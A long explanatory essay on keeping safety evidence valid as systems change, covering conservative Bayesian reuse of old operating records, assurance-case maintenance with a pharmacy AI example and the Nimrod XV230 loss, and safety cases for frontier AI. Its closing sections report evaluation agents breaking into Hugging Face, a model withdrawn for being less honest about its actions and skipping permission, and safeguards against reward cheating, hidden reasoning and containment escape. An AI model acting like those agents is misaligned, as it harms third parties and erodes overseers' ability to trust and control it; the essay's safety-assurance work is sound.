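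According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts operating experience only from an identical system under identical conditions of use. They consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict, because small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely do, though they give no figures for how rarely. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, also say that repeating substantial road tests for every new version of a car "seems unaffordable".

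### Taking the least favourable view

Between these extremes, an assessor can give the old record partial weight, depending on how strong the reasons are for thinking the new version is no worse. Bayesian inference, the standard way to combine such judgements with data, starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. But few assessors could justify a starting probability for every rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that when the record contains few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the unjustified details of these starting probabilities.

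Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem in three steps:

1. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million".
2. The method considers every set of starting probabilities that fits those beliefs.
3. It reports the lowest confidence in the system's safety that any of them gives once the clean record is taken into account.

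Zhao and colleagues apply this to a single version of an automated car. Before road testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the car's rate of fatal accidents is no higher than ε, a design goal 100 times better than the human rate p. In the least favourable case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses it is only slightly worse than human drivers. Such a car is too dangerous to accept but has the best chance of getting through the test without a death. The confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers after n miles without a death is then:

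θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal (θ = 0.9) needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident. A car that just meets the goal has a 99% chance of driving that far without causing a death, and a car as dangerous as human drivers has a 47% chance. Weighting these chances by the assessor's initial confidence gives 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 for the safe car and 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047 for the unsafe one, and 0.891 ÷ (0.891 + 0.047) = 0.95.

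This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, but only because the assessor was already 90% confident. With θ = 0.1, the same method requires 476 million miles. It can also be much stricter than RAND's method once deaths occur. Showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths takes about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion by RAND's method. Unless the assessor adds further beliefs, no amount of driving can show that the car is safer than its design goal.

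For an upgrade, the assessor adds a no-worse-than claim, the claim that the changed system is at least as safe as the version it replaces. If X is the unknown failure probability before the change and Y the one after it, the assessor's confidence in the claim is:

Pr(Y ≤ X) = φ

The method then weights each pair of values for X and Y by multiplying its starting probability by (1 − X)ᵐ(1 − Y)ⁿ, the chance that a system with those values would have m clean uses before the change and n clean uses after it. The confidence that the changed system is safe enough is the share of the total weight on pairs in which Y is no higher than the required level p. The least favourable starting probabilities are those that make this share smallest.

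### Winter driving as evidence for summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a change of season. The three researchers work at the University of Warwick. In their invented example, an automated car has driven in a city through autumn and winter, and its operator wants to know how safe it will be there in spring and summer. They count scenarios, which are short sequences of events on the road, and assume the following:

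- The car must fail in no more than 1 scenario in 1,000.
- Before the driving starts, the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.
- Difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. For this reason the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

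Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate 84.4% confidence that the car meets the requirement in summer, based on 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so each summer scenario is worth about eight winter ones.

The benefit then levels off. A long winter record can convince the assessor that the car is safe in winter, but it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. Summer might bring more cyclists, for example, and only summer driving would show how the car copes with them. The assessor's starting beliefs therefore limit how much confidence winter driving can give, however long the record.

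The paper omits the proof of its theorem, and the beliefs as stated appear to allow less favourable cases than those used to calculate these figures, so the real benefit may be smaller. The example also covers an exposure step, in which the car stays the same and only its operating conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

### When the system itself changes

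Zhao and colleagues had already studied a changed car. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The company then releases a new version, and the assessor has confidence φ that it is no worse. The least favourable starting probabilities contain only three cases. The table shows them for φ = 0.99 after the new version has driven 19 million miles without a death:

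| Case | Starting weight | Chance of both clean records | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions just meet the design goal | φ + θ − 1 = 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.881 |
| Both versions are slightly worse than human drivers | 1 − θ = 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| The old version is nearly perfect and the new one is slightly worse than human drivers | 1 − φ = 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.008 |

The confidence is 0.881 ÷ (0.881 + 0.038 + 0.008) = 0.95. In symbols, if we treat the nearly perfect version as one that never fails, it is:

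(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ⁿ ÷ [(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵐ⁺ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The last term contains n but not m, because the old version's miles cannot count against this case. Only the new version's own miles can. The result therefore depends heavily on φ. The figures for 100%, 99% and 80% come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two apply the same formula:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Miles the new version must drive without a death |
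|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 90% | about 117 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |
| 50% | about 300 million |

If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the old miles count in full. If that confidence, φ, is 80%, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain that this is because the assessor starts with less confidence in the new version. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its design goal and is 80% confident that the new version is no worse, which together guarantee only 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal (0.9 + 0.8 − 1). By the same formula, the new version needs fewer miles than the old one only if φ is above about 95%. At 50%, it needs more miles than RAND's method would require with no old record.

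An extremely long record for the old version can also increase the number of miles the new version must drive. If the old version drives many billions of miles without a death, the best explanation is that it is nearly perfect. A new version can easily be worse than that, so the small doubt about the upgrade grows.

Zhao and colleagues calculate confidence that a failure rate is below a limit. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) instead calculate the probability that the new system will fail the next time it is needed. This measure suits a system such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, which acts only on demand. If the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90% confident that its replacement is no worse, the worst-case probability before any testing is about 10%, because the remaining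 doubt allows for a replacement that fails every time.

Testing quickly rules out such an extreme case. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. After 1,000 tests of the new system without a failure, the worst-case failure probability falls to 1.04 in 1,000. No amount of further testing can bring it below 1 in 1,000, because the assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that the old system fails exactly that often and the new one is exactly as good. To get below this limit, the assessor needs evidence that the old system may be much better than 1 in 1,000, or even free of faults.

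Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse might take the probabilities worked out for the old system and use them as the starting point for the new one. This seems cautious but is too optimistic, because the new system could be just as good as the old one where the old one is very good, and better only where the old one is poor. In an example where the old system's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000, the two approaches give these results:

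| Clean tests of the new system | Failure probability by the shortcut | Least favourable failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 in 100,000 | 50 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 8 in 100,000 | 14 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 in 100,000 | 2.6 in 100,000 |

The shortcut is nearly right after a short test, but after 100,000 tests without a failure it understates the least favourable result by a factor of about three.

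The value of the old record depends on how confident we are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues compare their method with the classical calculation at 99% confidence, which uses only the new version's tests. With 90% confidence that the new version is no worse, their method needs 100,000 failure-free tests to reach a failure probability of 11.4 in 100,000, while the classical calculation needs only 40,394. With complete confidence, their method needs a little over half as many tests as the classical one for a stricter target. The comparison is rough because their method gives an expected value and the classical one gives an upper bound.

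These calculations also need good records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides when an automated car should brake in an emergency. They found that if a log records failures but not their type, even a deliberately cautious assessment can be dangerously optimistic. For example, if an upgrade halved how often a car braked needlessly but doubled how often it failed to brake for a pedestrian, total failures could fall while the car became more dangerous. Their example log also includes the software version behind each decision, which is needed to separate the old version's record from the new one's.

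Failures may also come in clusters, as when a car makes several mistakes in a row in sudden fog. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that if assessors suspect this and start with too little confidence in the system, a long clean record will eventually lower their confidence, because an unreliable system whose failures come in rare, long bursts can also produce such a record.

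### Using early operation to justify more

Operators of safety-critical systems often begin on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes operators who accept some risk at first, restrict how they use a system and relax the restrictions as confidence grows. Statistics can show how much expansion is justified after starting without failures.

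*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses airliners as an example. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, but an aircraft type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. The test flights cannot show that the type will be safe for its whole life, but they only have to support confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Those six months then help to support confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

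Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how far into the future a record of safe operation can support confidence in a system's safety. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system has no design fault that could cause a mishap, and it has run for a year without a mishap. They want to know how likely it is to run for five more years without one, under the same conditions and at the same rate of use.

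In the worst case, the remaining 10% of doubt is about a fault that is rare enough to stay hidden for a year but common enough to cause a mishap in the next five. That fault has a 70% chance of staying hidden in the first year and an 83% chance of causing a mishap in the next five. The probability that it exists, stays hidden in the first year and then causes a mishap is 0.1 × 0.70 × 0.83 = 0.058. The probability of a clean first year is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.97. After a clean first year, the risk of a mishap in the next five is therefore 0.058 / 0.97, or about 6%, so the engineers can be at least 94% confident that those five years will be free of mishaps.

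If a factory adds vehicles to the fleet at a steady rate, the forecast covers less time because total use grows with the square of time. The total reaches six times its present level when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √6, about 2.45, so one clean year supports the next 1.45 years instead of the next five. Five clean years support the next 7.2 years, or 5.8 if the factory doubles production at the end of those five years.

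A single mishap invalidates the forecast. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, because a system that is meant to have one serious accident in 100 million kilometres should not have one in its first 100,000. It becomes a weakness later, since even a safe fleet will have accidents if it drives far enough.

The 90% starting belief is also hard to justify for complicated systems. Bishop and colleagues find it plausible for a mining truck with a simple, well-tested safety device, but doubt that a consumer car that relies on machine learning could be free of faults. For such cars, they suggest starting from a belief that the failure probability is extremely small instead of zero, which would probably support only short forecasts at first.

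The method also requires that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, so it applies only between upgrades. If a firm releases six versions a year and has a separate 90% confidence that each is free of dangerous faults, the chance that all six are is only 53% (0.9⁶). Bishop and colleagues say that the old record can count in full if the firm convincingly shows that an upgrade has not reduced safety, which is again the no-worse-than claim.

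### Where confidence in the no-worse-than claim comes from

Engineers and regulators often rely on such claims, for example when US law lets a medical device onto the market because it is substantially equivalent to an older one. Littlewood and colleagues nevertheless knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on their confidence. Salako and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that could support one:

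| Evidence | Why the new situation should be no worse | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Better development methods | Better methods usually produce fewer faults | This particular system may be an unusually poor result |
| Known faults fixed | Those failures should no longer occur | The fix may introduce a new fault |
| Independent safety monitor added | The new system should fail only where the old one would also have failed | The monitor may cause trouble of its own |
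| Tests harsher than real use | Real use contains fewer of the difficult cases | Testers may have misjudged which cases are difficult |
| Milder operating conditions | The system meets fewer stressful inputs | Some new condition may be worse than it seems |

The safety monitor gives the strongest support, because the argument follows from the design and does not depend on estimating either failure rate. The Therac-25 radiation machine shows what can happen when engineers remove independent protection. Fixing faults is weaker evidence because a fix can be incomplete. If Skeel's account is right, the Patriot's time correction was incomplete. Littlewood and colleagues cite the reuse of Ariane 4's guidance unit on Ariane 5 as a case where engineers wrongly believed that the new conditions were no harsher.

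For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. In the automated-car example, 50% is too low for the old record to be useful. Salako and colleagues would base the probability on how often similar fixes have reduced reliability in the past. But by the 3/n rule, even a perfect history would need about 300 upgrades to show that fewer than 1% make things worse, and someone would have to establish that none of the 300 had raised the rate of a rare failure. That can take millions of uses for a single upgrade, and the no-worse-than claim was supposed to avoid this difficulty.

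Measuring the improvement directly is also hard, even for ordinary performance. *SGM* (2025), a study of statistical checks on AI systems that modify themselves, compared an image classifier before and after a change. Over 25 paired training runs, the change improved accuracy by 2.35 percentage points on average, but the statistical method could guarantee only that the new version was no more than about 80 points worse. This suggests that the method was too cautious for so few runs, and it gives little reason to doubt the improvement. A less cautious method would need fewer runs, but comparing rare failures in live use still takes very large samples.

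Small doubts about each upgrade also add up. If each upgrade independently has a 1% chance of making the system worse, the chance that none of them has made it worse is about 90% after ten upgrades and 61% after fifty. In the car example, a drop in confidence from 99% to 90% raises the required distance from 19 million miles to about 117 million. So a firm that relies on the record of a version ten upgrades back may need more new miles than if it had assessed the latest version separately, with the original 90% confidence in its design.

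None of the evidence in the table covers a capability step. If the pharmacy's AI model starts ordering stock as well as answering questions, a no-worse-than claim can cover only the answers. The pharmacy's bound for answers might be 3 in a million after a million safe answers, but its bound for orders would still be 3 in 10,000 after its first 10,000 orders without a serious mistake.

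## Keeping an assurance case valid as the system changes

Once the pharmacy lets its AI model order stock, it has strong evidence about the model's answers but weak evidence about its orders. Engineers use an assurance case to record which results support which safety claims. When the system changes, parts of the case stop being true, and its maintainers have to find those parts before anyone relies on the rest.

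### A small case and one change

In their templates for assurance cases, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build a case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so case writers divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A claim asserted without support is an assumption. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing a case as a tree, adds context for the claims, such as the version, users and conditions they cover.

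Suppose the pharmacy starts cautiously. Its AI model drafts answers to customers' questions, and a pharmacist reads each draft before the customer sees it. The service is open from 9 am to 6 pm, and the top claim is that it is acceptably safe during those hours. The pharmacy argues that an answer can seriously harm a customer in only two ways, by giving a wrong dose or by overlooking an emergency, and that the service controls both. This argument needs four smaller claims:

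| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 2% of the model's drafts about doses are wrong | 12 wrong drafts on 1,000 test questions |
| Pharmacists correct the wrong drafts | 100 errors planted in drafts, all caught |
| The model sends emergencies to a pharmacist at once | 300 invented emergencies, all sent on |
| An answer cannot cause serious harm in any other way | Hazard analysis by two pharmacists |

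By the 3/n rule, pharmacists who caught all 100 planted errors may still miss up to about 3% of errors. If 2% of dose answers are wrong before the pharmacists check them, at most about 6 in 10,000 should still be wrong when they reach a customer (2% × 3%).

The pharmacy then opens the service at night, when no pharmacist is on duty, and the model sends its drafts straight to customers. This is a capability step, because the model now works unattended. The model and its instructions are the same, so every old test still passes. But the opening hours are part of the context, and the maintainers have to check every claim made in that context:

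| Claim | What night opening does to it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2% of drafts about doses are wrong | People may ask different questions at night from those in the test | Recheck |
| Pharmacists correct the wrong drafts | Nobody reads the drafts | Broken |
| The model sends emergencies to a pharmacist | The model still sends them, but nobody is there to receive them | True, but no longer controls the hazard |
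| No other way to cause serious harm | The pharmacists had only daytime customers in mind | Recheck |

The maintainers work back up the tree from these marks. Neither hazard is under control at night, so the top claim fails then, though it still holds from 9 to 6. Up to 200 in 10,000 dose answers could now be wrong when they reach customers, compared with about 6 before.

### Repairing the damage

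Tim Kelly and John McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, described a general process of this kind in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001). It has five steps:

1. Notice something that challenges the case, such as a design change, a new regulation or an accident.
2. Find the claim, context or evidence that it challenges.
3. Follow the links in the argument to everything that could be affected.
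4. Decide how to repair the damage.
5. Make the repair, and check whether it damages anything else.

The last step is easy to underestimate because some fixes require new tests. The pharmacy could hire a night pharmacist, which would restore the broken claims almost as they were. It could also pay a pharmacist to review drafts by phone from home, but it would then need a new trial with planted errors, because the people in the original trial were awake and at work. Or it could instruct the model to send emergencies to the ambulance service at night. Changing the model's instructions can affect every answer, so the pharmacy would have to repeat the dose test as well.

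Following the links shows what a change could affect, but a person still has to judge what it does affect. It also can't reveal a dependency that nobody wrote down. Ariane's engineers knew why they had left three variables unprotected, but the reason was not in the source code, where someone adapting the software for a faster rocket would have looked.

### Evidence labelled with versions

Following links by hand through a large case is slow. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes giving each piece of evidence a version number and a list of the inputs used to produce it, with their versions. The documents that claims and context refer to also get version numbers. A program can then search the case for evidence based on an old version of an input, much as build tools find which files to rebuild after an edit.

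One example is a system that monitors the fuel level in a heavy road vehicle, which can lose its steering and brakes if the engine stops. Engineers simplify the software by merging one of its five threads (parts that run side by side) into another, which changes the design to version 1.1. The program detects that the proof that the threads can't get stuck in an endless exchange used an earlier design, and marks the proof as out of date. It can also mark the claim that the proof supports, which may describe a thread that no longer exists.

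For the pharmacy, suppose the supplier replaces version 4 of the model with version 5:

| Evidence | Inputs on its label | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Dose test | Model 4, instructions 2, dose questions 1 | Out of date |
| Emergency test | Model 4, instructions 2, invented emergencies 1 | Out of date |
| Trial with planted errors | Staff rota 1, planted errors 1 | No warning |
| Hazard analysis | Description of the service 1, results of the dose test | Out of date, because the dose test is |

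The hazard analysis does not list the model as an input, but it depends on the model indirectly, because the pharmacists used the dose test to judge how likely a wrong dose was. To catch this, the program has to trace each input's own inputs. In Jaradat and Graydon's example, the result of a life test on a component is used in an analysis of how the component can fail, and that analysis is used in a calculation for the whole system.

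The trial with planted errors perhaps should have had a warning. If the new model explains its answers more persuasively, pharmacists might catch fewer of its errors, but whoever wrote the label did not think of the model as an input. Night opening would have produced no warnings at all unless the opening hours were in a document with a version number. The method also depends on suppliers changing the version number when they change the model, and they may not, since the DeepSeek identifier stayed the same through ten releases.

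The search can also raise false alarms, since a harmless edit to an input makes every result based on it look out of date. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built the program when they published the idea, so they had no figures on how often it would miss something or raise a false alarm.

### One case for many products

The pharmacy might belong to a chain that lets each branch switch night service, ordering, delivery and reminders on or off. There would then be 16 possible versions of the service, each with its own safety argument. With ten such options there would be 1,024. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) write one case for all the versions and label its parts with the options they apply to. The claim that pharmacists correct drafts, for instance, would apply only where night service is off.

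When the product family changes, Murphy and colleagues' analysis works out how the change affects every product's assurance at once. A change to the ordering function, for example, would put the ordering claims in doubt for the eight versions that include ordering and could leave the other eight unaffected. They require that analysing the family and then picking out one product give the same answer as analysing that product alone. They had already used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify their method of building such cases, and they tried both that method and the change analysis on a family of medical devices.

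This standard guarantees that the combined analysis is as accurate as separate analyses. But if a separate analysis would miss a dependency, the combined one will miss it for all 1,024 products.

Murphy and colleagues' introductory example shows how much of an assurance case depends on judgement. Its top claim is that whenever a device raises an alarm, it eventually reaches a safe state. A program checks a formula for this requirement against a mathematical model of the device. The case also relies on expert opinion to support the claims that the formula expresses the requirement correctly and that a successful check rules out violations. After an upgrade, engineers can rerun the program automatically, but an expert has to reconsider the formula. For example, a device that took an hour to reach the safe state would satisfy the formula, because "eventually" sets no time limit.

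### Nimrod XV230

None of these methods helps if the case was wrong from the start. On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in flight over Helmand, Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, described the cause as "a pure technical failure" in a later speech to the nuclear industry. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

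Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that the Haddon-Cave Review blamed the loss of Nimrod XV230 on design flaws from three decades. Engineers added a cross-feed duct carrying hot air between the engines in about 1969, a branch from it to supply an extra air-conditioning unit in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The review concluded that the fire ignited at the duct, in a bay beside a fuel tank. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's finding that new evidence on the source of the fuel pointed to an overflow.

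The refuelling equipment and the hot-air duct had unrelated functions, but they became dangerous together because fuel from one could reach the other. Engineers who traced the 1989 change only through the systems it supplied or controlled would have missed the duct. They also needed to check what was nearby and where spilled fuel would flow.

An assurance case later gave the Ministry of Defence a chance to ask this about the whole aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the ministry's Nimrod project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The review called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it missed the key dangers. According to Parallel Project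 Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, competent work would have identified the fire risks from the duct and the refuelling equipment, and the aircraft would not have been lost.

### Writing a case to confirm what everyone believes

The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But those years covered several versions of the aircraft, and when work on the safety case began in 2001, the permanent refuelling equipment had been in service for only about 12 years. If that equipment caused one fatal fire every 20 years on average, it would still have a 55% chance of causing none in 12.

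People who already believe a system is safe tend to start from that conclusion when they write its assurance case. They look for a document to support each claim and treat a missing document as a gap in the paperwork instead of a possible danger. The argument can then become circular. For example, it may claim that an aircraft is safe because its fire hazards are under control, and that we know they are under control because an aircraft with such a good record must be safe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the Nimrod case as a "documentary rather than analytical exercise". Checking the documents in such a case would not reveal the problem, because every one of them can be accurate.

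Bloomfield and colleagues recommend looking for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold, and recording them in the case. Some defeaters are reasons to believe the opposite of the claim. For the Nimrod, one could have been "fuel can reach the hot duct during refuelling". Others are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as "most of the 30 years came before the permanent refuelling equipment". Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest a counter-case, in which someone argues that the claim is false. Someone writing one for the Nimrod would have had to look for a way the aircraft could catch fire, which required only fuel, a hot surface and a path between them.

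Recorded doubts also help after an upgrade. Suppose someone at the pharmacy objected that busy pharmacists might skim the drafts, and the manager answered that each pharmacist reads at most 20 an hour. If the number of customers doubles, this answer fails even though the system hasn't changed, and the maintainers can see from the case why the limit mattered.

### Indicators that test a claim in use

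Someone has to notice a challenge to an assurance case before anyone can repair the case. To help with this, UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, recommends safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt and nobody has knowingly changed the system.

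In the daytime service, the pharmacy could count how many of every 1,000 dose drafts the pharmacists correct. The claimed rate is below 2%, so an alarm could sound at more than 20 corrections. If the true error rate were 1.5%, about 8% of batches of 1,000 would set off a false alarm. If the rate rose to 3%, about 96% would set off the alarm. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect smaller rises.

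The indicator works only while pharmacists read the drafts. Once the service opened at night, nobody would correct its answers between 6 pm and 9 am, so the number of corrections would fall as the service became more dangerous. An indicator can depend on the same assumption as the claim it is supposed to test. The pharmacy would need a separate measurement for the night, such as the error rate a pharmacist finds in a random sample of the answers each morning.

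Indicators also need to measure something that happens more often than the harm itself. A count of fires at the Nimrod's hot-air duct would have given no warning, because the first one killed everyone on board. Risktec notes earlier incidents and warning signs that should have been a "wake up call". An indicator such as "number of fuel leaks or overheated ducts per year", linked to the claim that fuel cannot reach a hot surface, would have made such incidents part of the assurance case, though someone would still have had to act on it.

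### Cases for AI models that keep changing

Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues adapted this approach to the most capable AI models in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). They proposed a management system that links the claims in a case to indicators and to the current state of the model. Software checks whether the claims still agree with the latest results, and people revise any that don't. They demonstrated the system on a template for arguing that a model's hacking abilities are not dangerous, so the demonstration shows how the parts would fit together but not how well they would work with a model in use.

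*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety cases need more frequent revision for AI than in older industries, where the justification stays largely the same after validation until the next design change or certification. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training, and the risks shift with prompts, fine-tuning, scaffolding and use. A company that builds on someone else's model may not even control when it changes.

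Lee and colleagues offer four reusable argument patterns, including one for systems that developers repeatedly update and release. They also envision software that revises an assurance case after every round of design or testing, a validator that a regulator or an accredited outside body uses to check the case, and a registry of approved versions where overseers can trace changes.

Automatic revision can also make an outdated argument look current. The pharmacy's software could replace "12 wrong drafts" with "9 wrong drafts" after testing version 5 of the model, and the case would seem slightly stronger. But if version 5 can also order stock, the argument would still include only two ways the service can harm customers. A program can check whether the evidence is current, but a person has to reread the argument after each capability step.

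Many AI assurance cases rely on comparison. Lee and colleagues point out that testers often have no reliable right answers to measure against, so the testers argue that a system is "no worse than baseline", where the baseline may be a group of people or an older program that nobody ever certified. For an upgrade, the case also needs claims that the baseline was safe enough for this use, that the comparison covered every hazard, and that the new version can't do anything dangerous that the baseline couldn't.

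A poor result in such a comparison can be enough to stop a release. OpenAI used one in September 2026 when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted by the AI blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks.

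### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

An assurance case usually justifies putting a system into use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier, during reinforcement learning, when a model is trained by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. A model can already do damage at this stage, as when agents from OpenAI's own evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model.

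OpenAI says this documentation would ideally be a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult "due to the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". It is still working on a framework and offers the guidelines as a first list of what a case should include.

According to The Indian Express, the technical guidelines cover three areas:

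- **Alignment**, or getting the model to act as intended. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, track whether it recognises tests and set limits beyond which training stops. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that it does not learn to hide its intentions there.
- **Containment.** Developers should attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps, using intermediate versions of the model from the run itself, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
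- **Monitoring.** Live monitoring should detect unwanted actions, alert a person on call and pause the affected run before harm results.

Using intermediate versions of the same model deals with outdated evidence. An older model's failure to escape in a test is evidence about that model's abilities, and a more capable one might find a way out. Under the guidelines, developers should also be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models. This is the same kind of record as Jaradat and Graydon's list of inputs. If a model turns out to be dishonest, its developers need to know which other models learned from its output.

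OpenAI proposes that several senior managers review each case and that any of them be able to veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The reviewers would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would also be accountable for the case, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, and perhaps also to want it approved. OpenAI also proposes written dissents, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. These could serve the same purpose as a counter-case.

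The guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or by customers. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, alongside safety reviews between stages of development. The same month it signed agreements with four outside organisations whose assessments are to complement its cases. The excerpts in thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, list the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

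- Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- The model's reasoning would reveal an attempt.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about the model's reasoning, because a clean record is weak evidence if attempts would go unnoticed. If an upgrade made the model's written reasoning shorter and harder to follow, both claims would need new evidence, even though the log would still show no attempts. A new training run would also require reassessing what training had rewarded.

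Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including some of the evidence. Outsiders could then be unable to examine the support for some of the published claims.

### Whether these count as safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". They place these cases in the tradition of safety-critical industries and trace their formal use in the British nuclear industry back to 1965.

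Early proposals for AI used a different definition. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a structured rationale that AI systems are "unlikely to cause a catastrophe". The pharmacy's model could meet this standard while giving hundreds of customers wrong doses, because such errors are not a catastrophe in this sense. A case of this kind also requires less detail about the place of use, where the change to night opening caused harm. But a company that trains a general-purpose model cannot describe every pharmacy, school and office that will use it. It may be able to support only a narrow claim about the worst outcomes, and the pharmacy would then need its own case for the rest.

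Clymer and colleagues published two years before this criticism, so their paper does not answer it, but it does set out what an AI developer could argue. They describe four types of argument, and each is open to a different kind of upgrade:

| Argument | Why the system is safe | Upgrades that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It cannot cause a catastrophe, even if it tries | More training, new tools, better scaffolding |
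| Control | Safeguards would stop it | Wider permissions, or more skill at getting round safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause harm but reliably behaves well | Retraining or fine-tuning |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | A change to the advisers, or to the system they judged |

The argument that a system is unable to cause harm is the simplest to test, but an increase in capability directly weakens it. Developers whose models outgrow this argument have to argue from control or trustworthiness instead, which requires different evidence. They cannot repair the old case by repeating its tests, and they need the new evidence ready before the inability argument fails.

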